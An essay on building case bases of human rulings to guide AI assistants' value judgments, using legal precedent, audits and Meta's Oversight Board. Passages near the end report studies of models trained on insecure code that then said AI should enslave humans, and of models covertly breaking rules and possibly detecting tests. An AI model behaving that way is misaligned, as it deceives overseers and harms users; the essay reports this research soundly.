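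It is not always obvious which changes a model should ignore. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features of a situation that change people's moral judgments, including how close the people involved are to each other. If the elderly man wanted to hide his fall from a neighbor instead of his daughter, one judge might think the change made no difference while another thought it decided the case.

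### Looking inside the model

If researchers could see which features a model uses to reach a moral judgment, they would not have to infer them from its answers. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) give some of the most careful evidence so far. They made pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens (words or parts of words). Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ in prudence, manners, taste or quality of evidence. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and 227 pairs passed this check.

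The researchers tested 14 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In each, they had located ten attention heads (components that carry information between words) that strongly affected moral answers. These heads mattered just as much when the model judged rudeness or imprudence, so the models don't use them only for morality. Removing them also weakened the models' judgments on a separate set of ethical scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for removing ten random heads.

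Other internal features that looked "moral" mostly responded to the word "morally" in the prompt. A monitor built on them might report that an assistant was weighing an ethical question when the prompt only contained that word. The models did represent the difference between moral and other standards, and removing that information weakened moral judgments by 2% to 11% in seven of eight smaller models. These results come from short phrases and fairly small models, and they don't yet give designers a way to check whether an assistant distinguished a ruling because the man was confused or because the description sounded different.

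### Factors chosen by experts

The model lacks a standard for which features of a case are relevant, but experts can supply one by listing factors for it to look for. This makes a comparison easier to check, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models can reliably list the differences between cases once they have the factors. But the model can still misread the description of a case.

A list of factors also allows a test that needs no new rulings. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats a case base as part of a classifier that assigns outcomes to sets of factors. It applies the result model's test to every decision the classifier makes, including those on which no human has ruled. Suppose the assistant stays silent about a fall. A tester then adds only that a doctor has already examined the man, which is a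 factor for silence. If the assistant now decides to tell the daughter, it has made a mistake in at least one of the two cases.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

The most direct way to separate two features that always occur together is to rule on cases where they don't. Rulings on a confused man who asks for secrecy and a competent man who asks for nothing would each help to show whether the request or the man's competence mattered. If a case has ten factors, changing them one at a time takes ten more rulings, while covering every combination would take 1,024. But changing one factor at a time can miss factors that matter only together. For example, the daughter's question might justify telling her about a health risk but not about lottery tickets.

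Testing also requires such pairs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents in three simple games and tested them on "distinguishing levels," where the true goal and a proxy call for different behavior. In two of the games, every training method did well on ordinary levels, so those levels could not show which agents had learned the proxy. A random sample of past rulings could likewise fail to show whether an assistant had learned a proxy.

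Changing one feature at a time can create a new shortcut. If every small edit in the training set reverses the ruling, the model may learn that any small edit reverses the ruling. Frias's balanced design suggests using four kinds of variation. The table applies them to the original case of the fall, in which the man was thinking clearly and the ruling was to stay silent.

| | Same ruling | Opposite ruling |
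|---|---|---|
| Few words changed | he falls in the hall, not the bathroom | he is *not* thinking clearly |
| Most words changed | a neighbor retells the same facts | a neighbor retells the story of a confused man |

Different people should write the training and test pairs. Frias tried to repair the drift guard by also accounting for how many words the texts shared. The revised guard's balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the material he used to audit it but only 0.53 on separately written material (guessing gives 0.5).

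### Arguing both sides

A designer could ask the model to argue that a precedent applies, then that it doesn't, and only then to decide. None of these studies tests this method directly. The models in Zhang and colleagues' test were excellent at finding differences between cases, so they would probably produce useful arguments against following a precedent. But they were much worse at judging which differences mattered, and arguing both sides does not give them that judgment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results also suggest that asking for arguments first can change the verdict without making it more reliable.

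A model's arguments may be more useful as a warning that its verdict is unstable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked reasoning models the same question in three ways and looked for signs that they were rechecking their conclusions. When a model rechecked all three times, its verdicts agreed 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never did. The rechecking probably did not cause the disagreement, since different models tended to recheck the same difficult stories. An assistant could therefore argue the two sides in both orders and refer the case to a human judge if the order changes its decision.

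### Distance from every known case

The assistant could also measure how far a new case is from everything in the case base:

$$d(x) = 1 - \max_i \cos(x, x_i)$$

The system would refer a case to a human judge if $d(x)$ were above some threshold. This should catch a request on an entirely new topic, such as what to do with the man's ashes. But it would miss the confused man's case, which is very close to the competent man's, and it might refer a familiar case just because somebody described it in unusual words.

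Choosing a threshold is also difficult. In Frias's test, the best thresholds for texts that shared many words and texts that shared few differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the model and task. A threshold strict enough to catch a one-word reversal would flag almost every ordinary rewording.

Variation in the assistant's answers when it decides the same case several times may be a better warning for cases like the confused man's. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, this variation predicted which verdicts would change when the story changed. But it would not reveal that an assistant had confidently learned the wrong feature. An assistant that looks only for a request for secrecy will keep the confused man's secret every time, so designers still need a human ruling on a case where a confused person asks for secrecy.

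## Verdicts with reasons and verdicts without

Suppose a human judge rules that the assistant should tell the daughter about her confused father's fall, even though he asked it not to. The assistant now knows what to do in this case, but it still has to guess whether the ruling depended on his confusion or on something else about that evening. The judge can remove much of the guesswork by giving a reason.

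### What a reason adds

Caputo borrows an example from Hart, in which a father takes off his hat before entering a church so that his son will learn to do the same. The boy can't tell from watching which features of the act to copy. It might matter that his father used his left hand, or that he did it slowly. If his father says "we take our hats off in church," the boy can ignore the hand and the speed.

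A simple calculation shows how much a reason can add. Suppose that ten features of a case might matter, and the right ruling depends on two of them. The number of possible pairs is

$$\binom{10}{2} = 45$$

A verdict of "tell her" or "stay silent" carries at most one bit of information. Five verdicts can separate at most 32 possibilities and six can separate 64, so the assistant needs at least six well-chosen cases to identify the pair. No number of verdicts without reasons will separate features that always occur together. A judge can identify the pair in one sentence by naming the two features, provided that the judge names the right ones and the assistant can recognize them.

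Schauer (2009) explains in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he would carry one whenever rain is forecast, unless something outweighed that reason. In *Knight v. Kaiser Co.* (1957), a boy had suffocated under a pile of sand, and his parent argued that the pile was an "attractive nuisance," a hazard that tends to attract children. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim by explaining why sand piles in general don't qualify, so its reason applied to every other sand pile too.

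### How reasons expose mistakes

Having to write a reason can change a judge's mind. Schauer says judges often talk about judgments that "will not write," meaning they can't find an adequate legal justification for the result they wanted. Similarly, a judge inclined to let the assistant hide a fall from the family might find that the only reason she can give is that telling them is awkward.

A stated reason also gives later judges something to check. If an earlier judge wrote "stay silent, because his daughter is abroad and can't help," a later judge who learns that the daughter lives next door knows that the ruling was based on a mistake. With only the verdict, the later judge would know that she disagreed but not where the earlier judge had gone wrong.

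If a court gives reasons, others can even tell when it doesn't follow them. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the United States Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce property agreements that excluded people by race. The constitutional ban on discrimination applies to the state, not private individuals, so the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own action when its courts enforce it. As Schauer points out, this reason would also cover a racist condition in a will, or a shop owner who used trespass law to remove Black protesters. The Court was unwilling to go that far in later cases, and critics can call its reasoning unprincipled only because the Court wrote it down.

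### The cost of commitment

Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. People rely on the reason, so the court is expected to follow it later unless it has a good explanation for not doing so. The commitment covers cases whose details the court can't yet know, and a broader reason leaves the court less freedom.

In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against contraceptives because it violated a right to privacy. The Court could have decided the case by ruling only that laws against contraceptives are invalid, but its reason could also be applied to disputes that had nothing to do with contraceptives. In 1973 the Court relied on the right to privacy in *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion decision that *Dobbs* later overruled.

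Schauer therefore does not think every decision needs a reason. Juries give none, partly because twelve people would struggle to agree on one. Trial judges answer lawyers' objections with only "sustained" or "overruled", because explaining each ruling would stall the trial. Even when a court writes a full opinion, it may be wise to say no more than the case requires. Sunstein argues that the Supreme Court should usually prefer narrow reasons, while Schauer replies that a court that decides so few cases owes lower courts more guidance.

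An overly broad reason is more dangerous when an AI applies it, because the AI may do so in many households before any judge hears of the problem. Suppose the judge writes that the assistant should stay silent "because a person's medical information is his own." That reason would also keep the assistant silent about a man's epilepsy when he is about to drive his grandchildren to school. A narrow reason would settle fewer cases, so the judge could state a fairly broad one and say which applications she has not considered.

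### Agreeing on less

People on a panel may find it hard to agree on a broad reason for a verdict. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argues that participants in legal disputes usually don't need to. They agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling which fundamental principle justifies it. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein sees this as a source of social stability and a way for people with different values to show each other respect.

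An incompletely theorized agreement therefore includes reasons, unlike a bare verdict. A religious judge and a utilitarian could agree that the assistant should stay silent because a competent man asked it to and the fall was minor, leaving open only the deeper question of why his wishes matter. The assistant needs that narrow explanation most, because it can look for the same features in the next case.

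Sometimes a panel can't agree even on a narrow explanation. The panel of three, for example, agreed on silence for three different reasons. The table shows which later cases each reason would cover.

| Member's reason | Another minor fall | He stops taking his heart pills | A minor fall, but his daughter is a doctor and wouldn't be alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has a right to decide | yes | yes | yes |
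| The matter is trivial | yes | no | yes |
| Telling her would alarm her | yes | yes | no |

The unanimous vote doesn't show that the members agree only about the first of these cases. If someone records each member's reason separately, the assistant can follow the ruling in cases where all three reasons apply and ask about the others. A single compromise reason would lose this information.

Sunstein also worries that broad principles can lead to terrible decisions. According to Caputo, his example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld a law allowing the forced sterilization of people the state considered unfit. Holmes used an analogy, but Sunstein thinks he was really reasoning from the general public welfare, a principle so broad that it could justify almost anything. Testing the principle against a wider range of precedents might have shown what was wrong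 with it. This is a fair argument against one undisciplined use of a principle, but judges can also choose analogies that suit them.

### Dworkin's principles and Sunstein's cases

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges could not avoid broad principles. He read the law as a coherent set of principles about justice, fairness and proper procedure. In Caputo's summary, Dworkin's ideal judge, called Hercules, begins with several theories that might explain the precedents. He rejects any that don't fit most of the important ones or that don't state a principle of justice. From the rest, he chooses the one that shows the community's whole legal record in the best moral light.

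Suppose human judges have told the assistant to stay silent about a competent man's fall, but to report that he left the gas on in a shared building. Two theories fit both rulings. One is that competent adults control information about themselves unless other people are in danger. The other is that the assistant should keep secrets only about minor matters. The theories conflict if he stops taking his heart pills, which is not minor but endangers only him. Dworkin would ask which theory is morally better. Sunstein would ask whether missing pills is more like falling or leaving the gas on, and look for a modest explanation of the similarity.

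Sunstein's approach seems to leave less to the assistant, but it needs some standard for deciding which similarities between cases matter. Caputo reports that Sunstein accepts this. Sunstein at first argued that convictions about particular cases should take priority over general theories, and that narrow principles emerge as people make those convictions consistent. He later conceded that some higher-level theory is also necessary. Dworkin's approach, by contrast, seems to leave too much to individual judgment. He admitted that each judge would rely on a somewhat personal conception of the law, partly by instinct, so outsiders would struggle to predict the result. An assistant that chose the morally best theory for itself would also no longer be deferring to people.

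Caputo compares Dworkin's theory with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. Anthropic's researchers recognized that a principle such as doing what is good for humanity leaves the model to decide what "good" means. Caputo uses Sunstein's theory to defend training on cases instead, because cases show what people mean and let them agree on outcomes without agreeing on values. For example, people might agree for different reasons that an online service should treat minors differently from adults.

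But Caputo thinks verdicts without reasons are not enough. A model that learned only from verdicts might need examples of almost every possible situation to work out which similarities matter, and nobody could collect that many. He wants members of the public to deliberate about cases and store both their decisions and their reasons. He also proposes having a language model generate cases from principles people choose. This could reveal incompletely theorized agreements, in which people who started from different principles reach the same decision.

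*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which makes a similar proposal, warns that a language model may mostly write cases near the usual meaning of a word, where people already agree. It also expects trouble when a dispute is about fundamental values. For example, describing a patient in more detail won't always settle a disagreement about whether a competent adult may refuse life-saving treatment. In those cases, a panel should record that it is divided over a principle, so that the assistant doesn't take a narrow majority as evidence of a shared reason.

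Caputo's argument is legal and philosophical, not experimental. He discloses that he has since begun working with the University of Washington researchers developing the case-based approach. His best point is that cases and principles correct each other, because a case shows what people mean by a principle and the principle shows which features of the case they care about.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

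A judge may give a clear reason that is not what led her to her decision. Schauer describes the legal realists, American scholars who held that judges often sense the right outcome at once and look for legal support afterwards. He thinks many judicial opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid in this way.

Psychologists have found something similar in moral judgment. In the best-known experiment, from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and are not harmed by it. Most students said it was wrong. When the interviewer challenged their reasons, many gave up those reasons but kept the verdict. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that people usually judge by intuition first and then reason to defend the judgment.

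Critics doubt that the students lacked reasons. Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2015 that many people don't believe the story's assurance that nobody will be harmed. A person may also think that incest is wrong in itself, which is a reason even if no further reason supports it. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that people who endorse such reasons when shown them often fail to mention them unprompted or to apply them consistently. The story is also unusual because it rules out the ordinary reasons in advance. Ordinary disputes about an assistant usually leave several good reasons available, so dumbfounding may be rarer in them.

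A false reason may mislead an AI more than a bare verdict would. Suppose a judge dislikes the daughter's tone and rules for silence, but writes that the man has a right to privacy. An assistant that trusts this reason will apply that right in cases where the judge herself would not. But a reason that did not motivate the judge can still be useful, because people can accept it as the standard for later cases, just as they can hold someone to a promise whatever his motive for making it.

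Designers can check whether a judge's stated reason predicts her later decisions. Some weeks after the ruling, they could give her a case where the same reason applies but other details differ, without showing her what she wrote. If she rules the other way, her reason was probably incomplete or insincere.

### What AI systems learn from verdicts and reasons

Delphi, a model that Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released in 2021, shows how well a system can make moral judgments with very little reasoning in its training data. They trained it on about 1.7 million short moral judgments, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay." People who checked its answers accepted about 92%, compared with 52% for GPT-3, an earlier model that had been given no examples. Delphi also handled some changes of context well. For example, it condemned killing a bear to please a child but accepted killing one to save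 a child.

But Delphi also approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy." It had apparently learned that a pleasant-sounding purpose makes an act more acceptable, but not the limits of that pattern. Since Delphi gave only a verdict, users could see that the answer was terrible but not what had produced it. In a fuller account published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi applied what it had learned to new situations better than off-the-shelf language models did. It had been trained to predict the judgments of U.S. residents, and they also found social biases and limited knowledge of other cultures. They suggested combining judgments about cases with general principles, as the philosopher John Rawls had proposed for ethics.

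Delphi can't show whether reasons would have helped, because its designers didn't train a matching version with them. *Tell Me Why!*, which Andrew Lampinen and colleagues published in 2022, tests this more directly. They trained game-playing agents to pick the odd one out among several objects. In one version, the right object always differed from the others in color, shape and texture at once, so the reward could not show which feature mattered. Some agents also had to predict a short explanation that mentioned only one feature, such as color. When the researchers later separated the features, those agents tended to choose by the feature in their explanations. The competent men who always ask for secrecy pose the same problem, which more verdicts of the same kind could not solve but a reason could. The agents and their world were very simple, though.

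In a 2025 study, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, the model then gave bad answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The researchers also trained a version on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That version showed almost none of the wider bad behavior. Caputo cites the main result as evidence that models have a fairly robust concept of evil. The comparison also shows that identical answers can teach a model very different lessons, depending on the purpose given in the training data. This purpose came from the user and not from a judge explaining a ruling, so the study supports the value of reasons only indirectly.

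In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, also trained models to reason from written principles, to stop them from secretly breaking rules. In tests unlike the training material, the rate of covert misbehavior fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some of the improvement may have come from the models detecting that they were being tested. The figures also compare the models before and after training, so they don't measure how much the principles added beyond the verdicts. Jin and colleagues' results with short rules and example cases are hard to interpret for a similar reason.

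A better test would train copies of the same model on the same human rulings. One copy would see only the verdicts, another would also see the judges' reasons, and a third would see the verdicts with equally long explanations taken from other rulings. Comparing the second and third copies would show whether any gain came from the content of the reasons or just from the extra text. Researchers would then test all three on a type of dispute missing from the training set and compare their verdicts with new human rulings.

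### What a useful opinion should contain

An opinion written for an AI can be much shorter than a court's. The judge in the original case might have written:

> Stay silent, because he asked for secrecy and is competent. I considered the health risk, but it is small enough for him to accept. His age makes no difference. If he were confused, I would tell his daughter. I have not considered what to do if she asks directly.

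In the opinion, the judge names the two decisive features together, including the competence that "because he asked" left out. If she thinks either would be enough alone, she should say so.

She also distinguishes the feature that was outweighed from the one she thought irrelevant. A health risk is still a reason to tell the daughter, so a larger risk could change the result. She gave his age no weight, so the assistant should also ignore age when the man is younger. A bare list of "other facts considered" would hide this difference.

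The confused man's case tests the judge's reason as well as limiting it. If she had written only "because he asked" and then said that she would tell a confused man's daughter, the contradiction would have been obvious while she could still correct it. A useful nearby case should change one realistic feature and reverse the result. A case with an unconscious man would be too easy, since he couldn't have asked for anything.

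The last sentence keeps the ruling from covering more than the judge intended. When the daughter phones, the opinion shows that the judge left the daughter's question open, so the assistant can send the call to a human judge with the earlier opinion attached.

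## Which cases reach human judges

The assistant sends the daughter's call to a human judge because it doesn't know how to handle the call. A case base that grows this way contains the situations the assistant found hard, along with any that made someone complain. Situations the assistant handled without hesitation are rarely added, whether it handled them well or badly.

### Why close disputes go to trial

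Court records have a similar gap, because many disputes settle before a verdict. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein published a model of which disputes go to trial. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the model and reviews the evidence for it.

The model places each dispute at a point $y$ on a line, according to how far the defendant fell short of proper behavior. The plaintiff wins if $y$ is at or above the legal standard, $y^*$. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates $y$ with a random error whose standard deviation is $\sigma$. From these estimates, the plaintiff puts the chance that the plaintiff will win at $P_p$, and the defendant puts it at $P_d$. They go to trial if

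$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

where $C$ is their combined cost of a trial, $S$ is their combined cost of settling, and $J$ is the amount at stake. In other words, the plaintiff has to be more optimistic than the defendant by enough to justify the extra cost of a trial.

Suppose the defendant's estimate of $y$ is one standard deviation below the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly at the legal standard, the two sides put the plaintiff's chances of winning at 50% and 16%, a large enough gap that a trial is likely. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the standard, they put the chances at about 2% and 0.1%, and they will almost certainly settle. The same disagreement about the facts produces a much larger gap in a close case, so trials cluster around the standard.

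As both sides' estimates become more accurate, only the disputes closest to the legal standard go to trial, and about half of those fall on each side of it. Priest and Klein therefore predicted that plaintiffs would win close to 50% of trials, whatever the law required. The prediction assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake and that they always settle when some payment would leave both better off than a trial.

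### Evidence from the courts

Klerman and Lee find strong evidence that tried cases are not a random sample. In one study, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found little or no selection, but this result is unusual.

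The 50% prediction has much weaker support. Nearly all studies find a different win rate, though Joel Waldfogel found rates very close to 50% where few cases went to trial. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999) fitted the whole model to six types of case in *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes*, and it matched the data for four. An estimated two-thirds of American cases settle, rather than the 99% or so that Priest and Klein had thought, which means that the parties' predictions are much less accurate than the 50% result requires.

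The malpractice study also shows that selection doesn't always favor close cases. Doctors may know better than their patients whether they made a mistake. If doctors who were at fault tend to settle, the cases that go to trial will make doctors look more careful than they are.

An assistant that refers the cases it is unsure about will also refer close cases, but only by its own estimate of what is close. In Priest and Klein's model, the parties' errors average out to zero, and a plaintiff who rejects the defendant's view of the case can insist on a trial. The assistant's errors may all be in the same direction, and usually nobody is there to object, so its referrals could cluster around the wrong boundary.

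Even if the boundary is right, the rulings won't be a representative sample of all cases. Judges might rule "tell her" in half of the referred cases, although silence is right in nine out of ten ordinary ones. A generalizer trained on those rulings could tell families far too often. The case base would also lack the obvious cases that casuists used as paradigms, because the assistant would never have asked about them.

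### Vivid cases

Rare cases can also distort the reasons that judges write. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, questions the common belief that judges make better rules when they have a real dispute in front of them. A judge who writes a rule has to imagine all the future disputes it will cover, and she may expect them to resemble the present one too closely. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind, as when someone who has just lived through a hurricane tends to overestimate the chance of another. The judge also has to reach the right result for the people in court, which makes it even harder to think about anyone else.

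In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official had won a large libel award over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court responded with a rule that makes it very hard for public officials to win libel cases, and Schauer notes that no other country had adopted it in the forty years since. He argues that the Court would probably have chosen a different rule without those facts, though he doesn't claim that the rule is wrong. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert blamed a manufacturing defect for the failure of a tire that was bald and badly repaired. The Court wrote a rule on expert evidence suited to bogus experts, without serious data on how common they were.

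Schauer admits that his own examples may be unrepresentative, and that legislators also react to vivid events. Replying in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), Sherwin accepts that deciding cases can bias the rules judges make, but suggests that Schauer's overall view of the common law may be too severe.

A case base for an AI has the same weakness. Suppose the assistant keeps a man's fall secret and he lies on the floor for nine hours. A judge who hears this case might write "tell the family about every fall," and the assistant would then report thousands of falls that only bruised a knee. Before she settles on a reason, someone could show her twenty randomly chosen ordinary falls that her reason would also cover.

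Judges may also change a good rule because they see only its failures. If a ruling gives the right answer for 9,900 of 10,000 falls, the judges may hear about only the other 100. Schauer warns that courts in this position will keep adjusting rules that were already about as good as rules can be.

### Mistakes the assistant is sure about

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 cases in which someone falls and asks it to keep the fall secret. It refers the 100 cases it is least sure about to human judges and decides the other 900 itself. In 20 of those 900, the person takes a blood thinner, so even a light knock on the head could cause dangerous bleeding. No past ruling mentions blood thinners, and the assistant confidently treats these 20 cases as minor falls and tells no one.

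Even if the judges rule correctly on all 100 referrals, the case base will contain no sign of the 20 mistakes. After ten rounds like this, the judges will have given 1,000 rulings and the assistant will have made 200 mistakes of the same kind. Referring 200 cases out of every 1,000 might not help either, because the assistant may be surer about the blood-thinner cases than about most others. A referral could correct the problem by luck, if the assistant was unsure about something else in one of these cases and the judge mentioned the drug.

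Testing the assistant on the judges' past rulings would not reveal the problem. It might agree with them on 60% of the referred cases, since those were the hard ones, and be right on 98% of the rest. Developers could raise its agreement with the judges to 90% without fixing any of the 20 mistakes in the cases that were never referred.

### Who complains

Complaints can bring judges some of the cases the assistant was sure about, but only if somebody notices a mistake, traces it to the assistant, and is able and willing to object.

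Suppose the assistant wrongly tells families about ten falls and wrongly hides ten others. Eight of the people whose falls it disclosed find out, and half of them complain. Only one of the families it kept in the dark finds out, and that family has a 50% chance of complaining. The judges can therefore expect eight times as many complaints about disclosure as about silence (4 versus 0.5), although both mistakes were equally common. If they respond by making the assistant keep more secrets, it will wrongly hide more falls, a mistake they rarely hear about.

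For some harms, nobody is in a position to complain. A confused man may forget that he fell, and a man who lives alone may have no relatives who would ask questions. Other harms are spread thinly across many people. If assistants often give families evasive answers, people may gradually stop trusting the assistants, but no single family has much to complain about.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board rules on whether Meta should have removed posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads or left them up. Its members are independent of Meta, although Meta funds the Board through a trust. The Board is one of the few working institutions where people rule on a small number of cases for a largely automated system.

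The Oversight Board received 558,235 cases in 2024, 33% more than in 2023, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Meta referred eight of these, and users submitted the rest. The Board issued 65 decisions that year, about one for every 8,600 cases received.

The Oversight Board doesn't try to choose representative cases. Its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) task it with deciding about "important pieces of content," and in 2024 it deliberately took cases about elections, including ones on voter fraud and political satire. Choosing cases this way is a sensible use of 65 decisions, but it means we can't use them to estimate how often Meta makes mistakes.

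The appeals are not representative either. The United States and Canada accounted for 33% of the 2024 cases, while Central and South Asia, with about five times as many people, accounted for 7%. Some of this difference must come from who uses Meta's platforms, but people in some regions may also be less likely to know about the Board or to be able to appeal.

Some kinds of decision took years to reach Meta's Oversight Board. Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza* reported in June 2026 that the Board had taken up account bans after five years, in a pilot case that Meta referred. The banned user had threatened a journalist, and the Board agreed with the ban. The case drew more than 750 public comments, but it was very different from users' usual complaints, which were about bans without any explanation or chance to appeal. Whoever controls referrals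 can deliberately choose unrepresentative cases like this one.

The Board has still exposed mistakes that Meta's own checks missed. Of its 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page describes these as covering posts on which Meta reversed its decision after the Board selected the case. Gizmodo reported on three posts about abortion that an automated system had flagged as death threats. Human moderators upheld the flags, and Meta reversed the decisions only after the Board announced that it was considering the appeals. Because the moderators had agreed with the automated system, a process that referred only disagreements would have missed all three errors.

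A ruling's direct effect is narrow. Meta applies each one to "identical content with parallel context" when technically and operationally possible. That covers copies of a post used in a similar way, but not different posts that raise the same issue. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) explains that the Board puts the wider lessons into non-binding recommendations. By August 2025, the Board counted 60 of its 317 recommendations as fully implemented on the basis of published evidence, and another 47 as partly implemented.

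A single case can expose a general fault. In the Oversight Board case *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, Meta had removed part of a poem that a user had posted as a series of images. The moderators had seen only the image that contained slurs. The Board's ruling restored the post, but the Board could only recommend that moderators see the whole series in future. An assistant's designers could avoid this weakness by requiring someone to search for similar mistakes whenever a judge finds one.

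Disagreement rates from appeals are also easy to misread, because people mainly appeal the decisions they object to. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). This doesn't mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. The figure for cases about removed posts was 52%, which resembles Priest and Klein's prediction, but that could easily be a coincidence.

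### Random audits

The most direct way to find confident mistakes is to have judges review a random sample of the cases that the assistant did not refer. The malpractice researchers could measure selection only because experts reviewed settled claims as well as tried ones. In the example of the 1,000 falls, the chance that an audit of $n$ cases finds at least one of the 20 mistakes is roughly

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{20}{900}\right)^{n}$$

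| Cases audited | Chance of finding at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 89% |

Auditing 50 cases would increase the judges' work by half. A single blood-thinner case could reveal the whole problem if the judge recognizes why the drug matters.

Audits are much less likely to catch very rare mistakes. If the assistant makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, judges would have to review about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Designers can improve the odds by sampling dangerous situations more heavily, but only if they already know which ones are dangerous.

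The auditor needs the original record, because the assistant's summary may leave out the fact it overlooked. She should rule before she learns what the assistant did, so that its answer doesn't influence hers. The sample should include conversations in which the assistant saw no value question, because otherwise the audit will miss every case the assistant failed to recognize.

Privacy is a harder problem, because in a random audit a stranger reads a family's conversations when nobody has complained. Designers could remove names and ask for consent, but households that refuse may differ from those that agree, which would bias the sample again.

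### Weighting by frequency

Audits also let designers estimate what happens across all cases. They count each ruling in inverse proportion to its chance of reaching a judge. If $t_i$ is 1 when the judge rules "tell" and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is the chance that case $i$ reached a judge, and $N$ is the total number of cases, the estimated share in which the assistant should tell someone is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{t_i}{\pi_i}$$

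Suppose judges rule "tell" in 50 of the 100 referred cases and in 5 of the 50 cases audited from the other 900. The raw share of "tell" rulings is 55 out of 150, or 37%. But each audited case represents 18 of the 900, so the weighted estimate for all 1,000 cases is $(50 + 5 \times 18)/1{,}000$, or 14%.

Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of reaching a judge. It also works badly for complaints, because nobody knows how likely each person was to complain. Even a correct estimate of how common a case is does not measure how much it matters. If designers used the same weights to train the generalizer, a few grave cases could have almost no effect compared with hundreds of cases about bruises.

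### Constructed cases and active learning

Designers can also write cases for judges to rule on. This is an easy way to add the obvious cases that the assistant never refers to them, but a software team might not think to include someone on blood thinners. If an audit finds such a case, testers can then vary the dose and the force of the knock to find out where the right answer changes.

Active learning is a machine-learning method in which the model selects which cases people should label, usually those it predicts with the least confidence. This can save people a lot of labeling. Suppose 1,000 falls can be ranked by how serious they look, and the assistant should stay silent only about those below some point in the ranking. It could ask about the middle case, then the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. Ten rulings would be enough to find the boundary, because $2^{10}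 = 1{,}024$.

But the method assumes there is only one boundary. The falls by people on blood thinners look minor, so they rank low, among cases where silence is right. The search moves towards the apparent boundary and never goes back to check them. This is the known sampling bias of active learning. The evidence a model collects depends on its current predictions, so a confident but false prediction may never be tested.

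The usual remedy is to give every case some chance of selection, however clear it seems, and to record that chance so that the results can be weighted later. An assistant might refer all the cases it is unsure about and one in eighteen of the rest. Most of the rulings would still be on cases it is unsure about, and about one of the 20 blood-thinner cases would reach a judge in each round.

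## Conflicting rulings from different judges

A system that serves a million households needs many human judges, and some of them will disagree. Suppose one judge has ruled that the assistant should stay silent about a competent man's fall because he asked it to. A second judge, who hasn't seen that ruling, considers the case of another man who fell and asked for secrecy. His daughter later phoned, and the judge rules that the assistant should tell her because his health is at risk. The case record doesn't show whether he was competent. The two judges disagree about whether a request for secrecy outweighs a health risk.

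### Why judges disagree

One of the judges may have made a mistake, such as misreading the record or missing an earlier ruling. If so, the mistaken ruling should be corrected or withdrawn.

The judges may also have ruled on different facts that shared the same description. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, found this in American court decisions about drivers whom police had detained on suspicion of carrying drugs. One factor in the dataset is "vehicle contents suggest drugs." The government won some cases with this factor alone and lost others with this factor and several more in its favor. The full texts showed that the factor covered a strong smell of marijuana in the cases the government won, but a faint odor or some syringes in those it lost. Each court could have been right, so the remedy is to split the factor in two rather than withdraw either ruling.

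Finally, the judges may agree on every fact but have different priorities. If one puts privacy first and the other safety, correcting the record won't resolve their disagreement. People with the authority to decide must choose whose view applies, and where.

Morello and Ciabattoni add that some cases are so close that the same judge might decide them differently on different days. Designers can measure this inconsistency by having judges decide some of their old cases again. If judges contradicted their own earlier rulings 18% of the time and each other's 30% of the time, much of the disagreement between judges would be ordinary inconsistency, and only the remaining 12 percentage points would need another explanation.

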